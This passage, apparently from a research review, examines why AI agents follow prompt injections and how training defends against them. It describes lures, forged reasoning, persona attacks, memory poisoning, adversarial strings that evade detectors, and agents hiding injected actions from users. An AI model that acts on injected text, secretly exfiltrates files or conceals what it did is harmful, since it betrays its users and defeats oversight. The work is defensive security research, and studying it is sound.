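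A lure makes the attacker's step look like part of the job. A browser agent that meets a fake error message may follow the recovery procedure on the page because it is still trying to finish the user's task. In a 2026 attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a document described a file upload as a connectivity test with a "test" key. In these cases the agent can still be working for the user toward the same goal, since the attacker changes only which steps seem necessary to reach it.

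Such cases show that injected text can redirect an agent without an explicit command. They don't test the purest version of the prediction, though, because the Slack message and the EchoLeak email both described the action the attacker wanted, and a model could treat either as an indirect order. In the Arena, some attempts relied on false information, such as invented endorsements from other developers (3.5%) or a claim that a dangerous setting did the opposite of what its name suggested (1.9%). Because attempts combined several strategies, most of these probably also contained a request.

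A cleaner test would use an email that never asks for a contract, like the one about the office and its outside reviewer. If an agent sent the contract anyway, that would show that injected text can work without an order, though simple deception could still explain the result.

### Moving a model away from the Assistant

Deception alone would not explain a change of character. Researchers can partly measure such a change inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average over all roles to the average for the default Assistant.

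This direction roughly matched the largest source of variation among the roles in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the Assistant, while ghosts, bards and hermits were far away. Moving a model's activations along this direction also changed its behavior. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model from Alibaba. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo.

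Attacks that assign a persona paired harmful questions with prompts telling the model to be someone who would answer them, such as an extremist. These models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations toward the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, often because the model still engaged with the request but offered a harmless alternative.

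Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler intervention that acts only when the model has moved too far. If h is the activation at some layer, v is the direction of the axis and τ is a chosen minimum, they replaced h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation points toward the Assistant. The formula changes nothing unless this value is below τ, in which case it adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Applying the formula to several layers at once in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

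The models also moved along the axis when no one was attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they drifted away from the Assistant when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their consciousness. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding or writing. Requests for clearly defined tasks and technical explanations kept them there, and most agents mainly do this kind of work.

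How far a model was from the Assistant character depended mainly on the user's latest message and much less on how far away it had been before. This could help an attacker, because the hostile email in the inbox example is among the last things the model reads before it acts. It could also help a defender, because the user's next ordinary request might bring the model back to the Assistant character.

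Lu and colleagues put every persona in a system prompt or a user's message, where a model has good reason to accept a role. They did not test text that came through a tool, so their success rates of 65% to 89% are weak evidence of how well a persona would work in an email. The Arena provides the closest test with untrusted text. In about 5% of the attempts there, attackers told the agent that it was someone else, and these attempts succeeded about as often as the average. The two studies used different models, tasks and standards for success, so the gap between the Arena's 3.3% and Lu and colleagues' 65% doesn't measure how much less effective a persona is when it arrives in a tool result.

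### How much a new character changes

Even when a model adopts a character, the character may make little difference to what the model does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six recent models play the characters of 40 stories, starting each story partway through the plot. Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, they removed the persona, kept the events and facts of the story, and had the model choose again.

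The models recalled their personas throughout, but in about three quarters of the 2,824 choices analyzed, the action they chose without the persona was already one the persona would accept. The persona clearly changed the action in 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model. One character said in every interview that her supremacy came before any moral limit. But at one point where her persona called for force, she chose a more cautious action, as did the model without her persona.

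The choices most relevant to security are those where a persona called for force, threats, theft or deception. The models acted this way 80% of the time with the persona and 66% without it. The story so far therefore explained most of this behavior, and the persona added 14 percentage points. This fits easily with simulator theory, because the story still showed how the character had behaved earlier, and a model could infer the character from that. These percentages probably overstate what an agent would do with a real mailbox, because fictional acts harm nobody.

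If the pattern holds for agents, an attacker would gain more from changing the apparent situation than from announcing a new persona. An email that assigns the agent a persona must also give it a reason to seek the contract.

### How the Waluigi effect has fared

In 2023, Nardo proposed the Waluigi effect, the conjecture that a well-behaved character makes its villainous opposite easier to bring out, and that the villain then tends to stay. Later studies have not tested the whole conjecture directly, but they give evidence about both parts.

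When the models that Lu and colleagues studied moved to the far end of the axis, away from the Assistant, they usually became theatrical or mystical. They did not turn into an evil version of the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), so leaving the Assistant does create some risk. That risk depends on which character takes over. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

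The evidence gives less support to the idea that a model keeps playing a villain. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000, and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. Over time, the models answered more as they did without a persona, and their refusals of unsafe requests rose toward the normal level. The personas faded faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when they asked the characters about themselves.

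Lu and colleagues saw a similar return in one conversation. They told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, the model's activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. In this case the Assistant was the stable character, contrary to Nardo's argument.

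These results don't cover every form of the conjecture. The researchers assigned the bad characters openly, whereas Nardo was mainly concerned with a good character that turns out to have been pretending. Emotional conversations can also keep a model out of the Assistant character for many turns, though the user keeps giving it new reasons to stay out. In an experiment closer to what Nardo had in mind, training on insecure code produced broader malice, but that change came from training, not from text in the context. The conjecture now gives little reason to expect that one bad step will permanently turn an agent that reads email into a villain.

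### Text that outlasts the session

An attacker doesn't have to rely on the model staying in character if the agent saves the injected text. Many agents save notes about the user or load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and some have a file that describes their own personality. If an injection gets the agent to write to one of these files, the attacker's words will be in the context the next time the agent starts, even after the original email is gone.

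Security researchers have already demonstrated injections that persist. In 2024, Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which Dziemian and colleagues cite as one of the attacks on real products. In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer attacked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Damianakis and Psounis describe a web page that contained forged user words and forged agent reasoning to get OpenClaw to run a script, which then planted persistent instructions.

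Saving the text can also hide where it came from. Damianakis and Psounis say that memories an agent extracts automatically should have no authority, while the user's own settings should have some. A model that finds a sentence in a settings file can't tell from the sentence alone whether the user or an earlier injection put it there. The software may also load the file near the start of the context, where at least one model tends to mistake what it reads for system text.

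Altering an agent's personality file would be the most direct way for a stranger to change its character. Personas fade over long conversations, but the software would reload this one at the start of every session. Most attackers have little reason to do this, however. A saved instruction, such as one to forward every new contract, is simpler, and the user is less likely to notice it because the agent's manner stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly treat memory as another way to deliver familiar attacks.

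### Task or character?

Available evidence suggests that injections usually change an agent's task or its beliefs, and seldom its character. Damianakis and Psounis analyzed 13 publicly disclosed attacks on real products from 2024 to 2026. Only two changed the apparent situation. In one, the attacker told Anthropic's computer-using agent that it was in a security-testing sandbox, and in the other, the attacker told a coding agent that its environment was safe. Both attacks also contained a direct instruction, and neither gave the agent a new persona. The best-known case of a changed character is still the 2023 Bing Chat demonstration, in which a web page turned the chatbot into a "Social Engineer".

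The Arena provides less direct evidence. It measured separately whether the agent took the harmful action and whether its reply met the other criteria, such as hiding the injection. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met those criteria only 24% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that does what the attacker wants and then tells the user about it has a new task but has kept some of the Assistant's openness.

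An agent that hides the action hasn't necessarily become dishonest. About 44% of all attempts included an instruction to act silently, and an agent that believed this instruction came from its user or developer would be obeying it by staying silent. Replies could also fail the criteria for reasons unrelated to honesty, so the 24% figure is only a rough guide.

The prediction that injected text can redirect an agent by changing the situation or character, without giving an order, has partial support. Some successful attacks present false situations, and some lures work without sounding like commands. But nearly all of these attacks still describe what the attacker wants, so whether an order is unnecessary remains mostly untested. Most of the evidence for changes of character comes from cases where users or developers asked for them.

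Researchers could test whether injected text changes an agent's character by measuring the agent's position on the Assistant Axis while it reads hostile emails. If the agents that send the contract have moved far from the Assistant, keeping them close to it should prevent many of the attacks. This would do little if they are already close, because they would be sending the contract as ordinary helpful assistants.

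## Rival explanations: obedience training, missing separation of code and data, and gullibility

If an agent can send the contract while still behaving as an ordinary helpful assistant, we may not need simulator theory to explain why it does. Perhaps training taught the agent to obey any instruction it reads. Perhaps the cause is that nothing in a language model separates instructions from data, or that neural networks have quirks an attacker can exploit with a meaningless string. Or agents may be more gullible than people. Each of these explanations predicts something that simulator theory doesn't, though few experiments have tested any of them in isolation.

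### Training models to obey

Post-training rewards a model for following instructions. If it rarely shows the model instructions it should ignore, the model may learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) conjectured that models trained to understand instructions become so good at it that they also follow the ones they find in data. If so, a base model should mostly ignore the hostile email. Simulator theory predicts that susceptibility comes from pretraining, so base models should be vulnerable too.

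In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) based a defense on the obedience explanation. An ordinary application gives a model the developer's prompt P and some data D. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo respond to P + D for about 400 harmless inputs, then trained a base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, to produce the same responses from D alone. The resulting model performs one task, such as summarizing reviews, and its input contains no instruction from the developer.

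They did this for seven tasks and attacked each model with 13 injections that told it to output only the word "HACKED". The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time on the single-task models, which did their tasks almost as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Only two of the 23,400 inputs containing an injection succeeded against the single-task models.

This doesn't show that obedience training was the cause. Piet and colleagues blamed injection on both instruction training and the mixing of instructions with data, and their method removes both. A model trained on a single task is also unlikely to write much else.

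Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, came closer to isolating the cause. They trained three base models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 1,500 product reviews paired with summaries, none of which contained instructions. They attacked each model with 144 prompts from a program that mutates and recombines injections. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injection every time, despite its single-task training. The base models followed it 10% to 25% of the time.

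Instruction training therefore seems to matter a great deal, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is also much larger than the other three. But the base models still tended to obey words like "append" and "rewrite", which Suri and McCrae attribute to the tutorials and forum answers in pretraining data. When an injection mentioned Python or scripts, they often wrote code instead of the summary. We would expect this under simulator theory, because the input had started to resemble a programming document.

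### Base models and their post-trained versions

Two studies from 2026 compared base models directly with their post-trained versions. They are Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*

| Model | Attack success, base | Attack success, post-trained | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
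| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 28% | Wen and colleagues |

Post-training made the first four models easier to inject and the fifth harder. The difference probably comes from what the two studies measured. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the injection sits in a document or a tool result, and the attacker wants the model to call a tool. The attack might fail on a base model because the model is bad at writing tool calls, even if it would otherwise follow the injection. Their four pairs of figures are all multiples of 1/42, so each percentage probably comes from a few dozen attacks, and the small rise for InternVL3.5-38B could be noise.

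Wen and colleagues gave the model the role of a customer-service assistant that should discuss only one company's products, then had the user tell it to do something else. Post-training teaches models to keep to such a role, and base models haven't had that training. The result is therefore better evidence about how well a model follows its system prompt than about how it treats a stranger's email.

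GPT-3 is a cleaner case than these recent base models, because OpenAI trained it before chatbots became common. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, asked models to translate questions, some of which began with an instruction to answer the question instead. When translating from English into German or French, the largest GPT-3 model abandoned the translation far more often than the mid-sized ones, even though the GPT-3 models had been given an example of a correct translation. Untuned Llama 2 models also got worse with size, but a single example largely removed that trend.

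The measurement was crude, because any output that didn't end in a question mark counted as a failure. But the GPT-3 result is hard to explain by instruction training, since those models had none.

### What obedience training adds

Experiments with images test the obedience explanation more directly. Instruction training uses mostly text, so a model should be less inclined to obey the same words in an image. Zhang and colleagues first checked that six models could follow an instruction in an image, and the models nearly always did. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the typed one. Converting hostile documents to images lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 75% to 0%, though the model could still answer questions about the documents.

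The researchers then trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images. Injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often after this training, even though the training data contained no attacks. This is good causal evidence that teaching a model to obey one kind of input makes that input more useful to attackers. It doesn't show that all obedience comes from such training. The base version of InternVL3.5-38B already followed half of the typed injections, but only 2.4% of those in images.

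The prediction that susceptibility appears without instruction training holds only in a weaker form. Base models, including some that predate chatbots, do follow some embedded instructions, but almost all of the susceptibility measured in Qwen3.5-9B appeared with post-training. Pretraining seems to make injection possible, while later training strongly affects how often it works. A theory based mainly on pretraining would not have predicted an increase from 2% to 69%.

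### Whether capable models are easier to inject

If models fall for injections because they are good at following instructions, better models should fall for more of them. Early studies found this pattern. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 models on tasks such as answering questions about emails. Models that people rated more highly in general use were more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64. GPT-4 was the most vulnerable, at 31%, compared with an average of 12%. Coding tasks showed no such correlation.

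*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported a similar pattern for models told to repeat or capitalize sentences without following instructions inside them. Performance improved until training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then declined as larger models began to follow the injected instructions. The smallest models had resisted those instructions partly because they couldn't do the original task either. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in still larger models on six of eleven tasks from the same research contest.

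By 2026, capability alone was a poor predictor of how vulnerable a model was to prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues ran the same seven attack templates in AgentDojo against several leading models. The attacks never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and worked 0.8% of the time on GPT-5.5, but 83% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *RAISED* (2026) describes the open model Qwen3.8-27B as having low attack success rates on two agent benchmarks without any added defense. A model needs some skill to carry out an attacker's instruction, but among models with that skill, other differences now matter more.

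In February 2026, users found that Google Translate would sometimes answer a question written in Chinese instead of translating it if they added a line in English asking for the answer. The LessWrong post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* reports reproducing this about half the time on one question. If users had reached a base model, this would be striking evidence for simulator theory.

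They probably hadn't. The system described itself as a large language model trained by Google, which would be unusual for a model that had only learned to predict text before chatbots existed. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* links the behavior to Google's switch to Gemini models in late 2025, and Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) found that the older Classic mode was unaffected. Several readers of the post couldn't reproduce the behavior. If Google adapted an instruction-trained model for translation, the case resembles the GPT-3.5 Turbo result in Suri and McCrae's experiment, where a narrow task didn't remove the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

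Obedience is a weaker explanation for a trick that Giles Thomas (2025) describes trying on ChatGPT and Claude in *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier*. During a guessing game, he sent one message containing several invented turns, in which the chatbot told him that he had guessed correctly. The message ended by asking whether he had won. Both chatbots said yes, even though the invented turns contained no orders. Thomas thinks the models generalized from their usual chat format and accepted the fake transcript as part of the real one. They may also have been playing along, since nothing was at stake.

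### No boundary between instructions and data

Security specialists often start from how the software is built. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts language models with databases, which process instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, whether the text it is given is an instruction or data. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the tool to approve it, nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat that line as data.

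David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. In the inbox example, the stranger can't open the user's files, but the agent can. Programmers know how to fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C argues that they can't fix this one completely, because training and warnings only add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

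The missing separation of code and data explains why a wrong prediction can do so much harm, and why developers haven't found an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. It explains much less about which emails will work. It is compatible with an attack success rate of 0.8% or 83%, and it doesn't explain why forged reasoning works better in the model's own style than in ordinary prose. The premise about next tokens is no stronger than the trivial reading of simulator theory, so it doesn't establish that the problem is permanent.

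Suri and McCrae's experiment also suggests that putting instructions and data in separate places isn't enough. Training had put the developer's task in the models' parameters, so the input needed to contain only reviews. That is about as close as a language model gets to a database that receives its command separately from its data. GPT-3.5 Turbo still obeyed every injection, presumably because it treated instructions in the reviews as commands.

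Wen and colleagues looked for the layers that determine whether a model complies with an injection. A simple classifier using first-layer activations could perfectly separate tool results with an injection from matching ones without. They then took cases in which a model had complied with an attack and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with the average from cases in which it had resisted. This had almost no effect in the first third of the layers, but in the final third it reversed the model's compliance in 77% to 92% of cases across their main tests.

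So a model can represent an attack early on without that information determining its behavior. These results refine David C's claim that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. The model may represent the difference, but nothing forces it to act on that difference.

The intervention worked much less well outside the customer-service setting. On more varied attacks from public collections, it reversed compliance only about 12% of the time, and on agent tasks it did no better than a random change. An agent's decision may be spread over many tokens, with no single point where a defender could intervene.

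### Strings that mean nothing

Adversarial examples are inputs optimized to make a neural network fail. For language models, these can be strings of word fragments and punctuation that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. No character would find such a string persuasive, and it contains no sensible clue that the Assistant has become someone else. If models respond only to what a text implies about its speaker and situation, these strings shouldn't work.

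Marks and colleagues accept that this seems to conflict with their account and offer an explanation. The optimization looks for a string that makes the reply begin with agreement, such as "Sure". After that opening, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. They compare the string to a drug that intoxicates a story's author, who is still trying to write the same character but doing it badly.

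Supporters could use this reply to dismiss any attack the theory fails to explain as a bug, but part of it is testable. Researchers could let a string produce the agreeable first words, then remove the string and see whether the model continues to comply. They could also keep the string but make the reply begin with a refusal. If the opening words cause most of the compliance, the model should comply in the first case and refuse in the second. If the string has changed the character, the model should tend to return to compliance even after the refusal. For an agent, the first few tokens of a tool call could play the same role as "Sure".

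Bayes' rule also suggests that a bug could be a bad estimate of the likelihood ratio between hypotheses about the speaker. A meaningless string is extremely unlikely under every hypothesis, and pretraining included almost no such text, so the model's estimate of the ratio could be much too high or much too low. An optimizer can search for strings where the error favors the attacker. The model would then be a good simulator only on ordinary text.

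An experiment by Wen and colleagues is relevant to this question but can't settle it. They optimized a 20-token string on 20 attacks and added it to 280 others. Compliance fell from 28% to 10%, so the string failed as an attack. When the model still complied, replacing the activations in the same late layers reversed its behavior every time. We don't know whether a string that worked would also act through those layers.

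In a separate test, a string optimized to hide attacks from a detector that reads the model's activations cut that detector's success from 100% to 48%, but had almost no effect on a detector that reads only the text. That fits the idea that these strings exploit quirks of a particular network, though evading a detector isn't the same as changing what a model does.

### What a fast-food worker knows

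In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan ask why a drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the cash drawer to a customer who slipped that request into an order. People have instincts about what is normal, experience in judging whom to trust, and training in job procedures. They consider what they see, who is asking, and what is appropriate for their role. When something feels wrong, they stop to think or ask a manager.

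Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all these kinds of context to similarity between texts. They describe models as overconfident, eager to please and easily fooled by flattery or false urgency. A chatbot asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money will answer no, but it may not distinguish serving a customer from answering a hypothetical question.

Simulator theory would describe that last problem in nearly the same way, as uncertainty about what situation the text comes from. But the theory also makes the gullibility puzzling, because pretraining data is full of scams and of people who see through them, so a model should be able to play a suspicious clerk. Post-training may have selected a more obliging character. Schneier and Raghavan likewise call the eagerness to please a training choice, but admit that nobody knows how much of the wider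 problem comes from training and how much is inherent.

Another answer is that the agent has less information. An employee would know whether the company uses an outside reviewer for contracts, and could ask a colleague. An agent may have only the morning's mail. People also fail when someone controls enough of what they know. Schneier and Raghavan mention a caller who posed as a police officer and got restaurant managers to strip-search employees. They don't measure how people compare with models. A fair comparison would give people exactly the text the agent receives and ask them to choose its next action.

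Existing experiments don't support the simplest version of the gullibility explanation, in which persuasive text works best. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, emotional appeals did worse than average and claims of urgency did about average. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning worked almost as well when its grounds were absurd as when they were plausible. Forging the speaker mattered more than giving a good reason. But a broader idea of gullibility could include role confusion, since a con artist in a bank manager's uniform also relies on impersonation.

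### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience training | Base models mostly ignore injections | Attack success on base models ranged from 2% to 65%; post-training raised it in four models and lowered it in one |
| No boundary between instructions and data | No model becomes completely immune, and the harm depends on the agent's permissions | Consistent with the record so far, but also with very different success rates |
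| Adversarial examples | Text can work without meaning anything | Such strings have broken safety training; Wen and colleagues failed to raise compliance with one |
| Gullibility | Persuasion and pressure work well | Urgency was about average, and absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones |
| Simulator theory | The apparent speaker and situation matter, even without an order | Changing the style changed behavior; attacks without any order remain mostly untested |

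Several of these explanations can be true together because they concern different steps of an attack. The missing separation of code and data lets a stranger's text influence the agent's next action. Role confusion can make the agent treat that text as if it came from its user. Obedience training can make the agent comply even when it identifies the source correctly, and its permissions then determine how much damage it can do.

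Zhang and colleagues write that a language model is "neither a SQL parser nor a human reader", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on comparisons with either databases or people. Turning a document into an image can make an injection much less likely to succeed, even though the document's arguments and the agent's permissions stay the same. Obedience training predicts this effect, while gullibility and the missing separation of code and data do not. Simulator theory can accommodate it by supposing that text in images usually appears as something to describe.

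The obedience explanation and simulator theory differ most in what they predict about an email that gives no order. If obedience is the whole cause, such an email should have little effect. The two explanations also have different implications for training. A model that has learned to obey too widely could be trained to ignore instructions in tool results, but that training would help less if the model mistook a tool result for its user's request.

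## Training models to resist, and how far it has worked

Developers have trained models against prompt injection since at least 2024, and on some tests attacks now reportedly succeed a few times in a thousand attempts. The strong reading of simulator theory predicts that such training makes bad continuations rarer but that persistent attackers will still find them. Falling success rates fit this prediction, but they would also fall if developers were gradually solving the problem. To distinguish the two, we have to look at how trained models do against attackers who keep revising their attacks.

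### Learning which source to obey

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated conversations in which text from sources of different rank either agreed or conflicted. In one agreeing example, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into separate instructions, placed these in different messages, and trained the model to follow them all. When the texts conflicted, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict, so in the inbox example the model would learn to write the summary it would have written without the hidden paragraph. The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo also resisted some types of attack left out of its training, including jailbreaks.

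*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined training with a stricter input format. A program puts the developer's prompt and the data in separately marked segments and deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that a stranger can't forge them. The researchers then trained a base model to follow instructions. In some training examples, they added an unrelated instruction to the data and trained the model to ignore it.

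*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also showed the model what a wrong response looks like. For each input x containing an injection, the training data has a response y₊ that follows the developer's prompt and a response y₋ that follows the injection. Training reduces the loss

−log σ(c · [log(π(y₊|x) / π(y₋|x)) − log(π₀(y₊|x) / π₀(y₋|x))]),

where π₀ gives the probabilities of the model before this training, π gives its current probabilities, c is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The square bracket measures how much training has raised the log odds of the good response over the bad one. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. With c at 0.1, raising the odds a thousandfold lowers the loss to 0.41, and raising them a millionfold lowers it to 0.22. Training therefore keeps pushing the two responses apart long after the good one has become more likely. Chen, Zharmagambetov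 and colleagues reported success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than the ones in their training data.

A model can do well on such examples without learning what the developer intended. The instruction it should ignore is in a low-ranking segment but also looks out of place, and the model can respond correctly by using either clue. Wang and colleagues found this problem in GPT-3.5, which learned to treat a suspicious line as untrustworthy even when the developer had written it.

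### Attackers who know the defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether published defenses still work against an adaptive attacker, one who sees how a defense responds and revises the attack. They tuned attacks to each of 12 defenses against injections and jailbreaks, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, and changed the best ones. About 500 people also attacked the defenses in a competition. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

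The prediction held for these defenses. Training had stopped the attacks that the developers tried, and persistent attackers found others. But academic groups had built many of the defenses with modest resources, so a company that spent far more on training might do better. Still, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

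### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed set of training attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a way to keep producing new attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models, and this training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

Each training scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards it when an attack succeeds. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defender models, which earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could earn the reward by ignoring all mail.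 As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker versions in training each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private because a model this good at attacking agents would be useful to criminals.

In a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

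An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that use forged reasoning, the type that Ye and colleagues studied. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. The odds of success therefore fell by a factor of at least 171. In the earlier worked example, where each sentence multiplied the odds by four, an attacker would need about four more sentences to make up the difference. This is only an illustration, because success rates don't directly measure a model's beliefs, but it shows how a large drop in the success rate can correspond to a modest amount of evidence.

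In scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who uses different methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content.

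Attacks that originated with people give a better idea of how far the training carried over. The security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the Arena, selected 1,130 attacks from a later competition and tested them on many models. According to Anthropic, which published the results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 was hardly any safer against these attacks than its predecessor, although it was the first model OpenAI trained with the finished GPT-Red.

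### Fixed and adaptive tests

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Results from different tests can look comparable even when the attackers had very different advantages. A fixed test uses the same prewritten attacks on every model, while in an adaptive test the attacker learns from a model's responses, though sometimes that model is older than the one being tested.

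| Model | Setting | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen | Adaptive | 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and screen | Fixed, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Graphical screen | Adaptive | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
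| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Prewritten by professionals | 3.70% of attempts, or 0% with added safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and screen | Fixed, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% for one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and screen | Fixed, 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections | Written by GPT-Red | 0.21% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools and screen | Fixed, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |

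Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, it resisted every attack while coding, but attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios when it operated a graphical interface. Added safeguards lowered that rate only to 57.1%. These percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in later tests of this kind.

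Claude Opus 5 did much better on screen-based tasks. In the browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. None succeeded with "auto mode" on, a safeguard that scans incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous tool calls. That result is for the model and safeguard together; against the model alone, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. The true rate with auto mode may also be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent might meet, and attacks could succeed in about 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes one time in 20.

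Anthropic first called the browser test adaptive. In its September card, Anthropic explains that for a version with 110 scenarios, the testers developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. So skilled people developed the attacks, but they didn't adapt them to Opus 5.

Success rates also depend on which attacks are selected. When Gray Swan expanded its fixed set to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, though Anthropic had also changed the setup so that some requests went to an older model. For the larger set, Anthropic reported results only for models that the competition's participants had not attacked directly, since models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates are for attacks designed for other models.

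OpenAI's training against GPT-Red seems to have carried over better to other attacks with GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell roughly threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures count attempts differently, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, but the model again improved most against the attacker used in its training.

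### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

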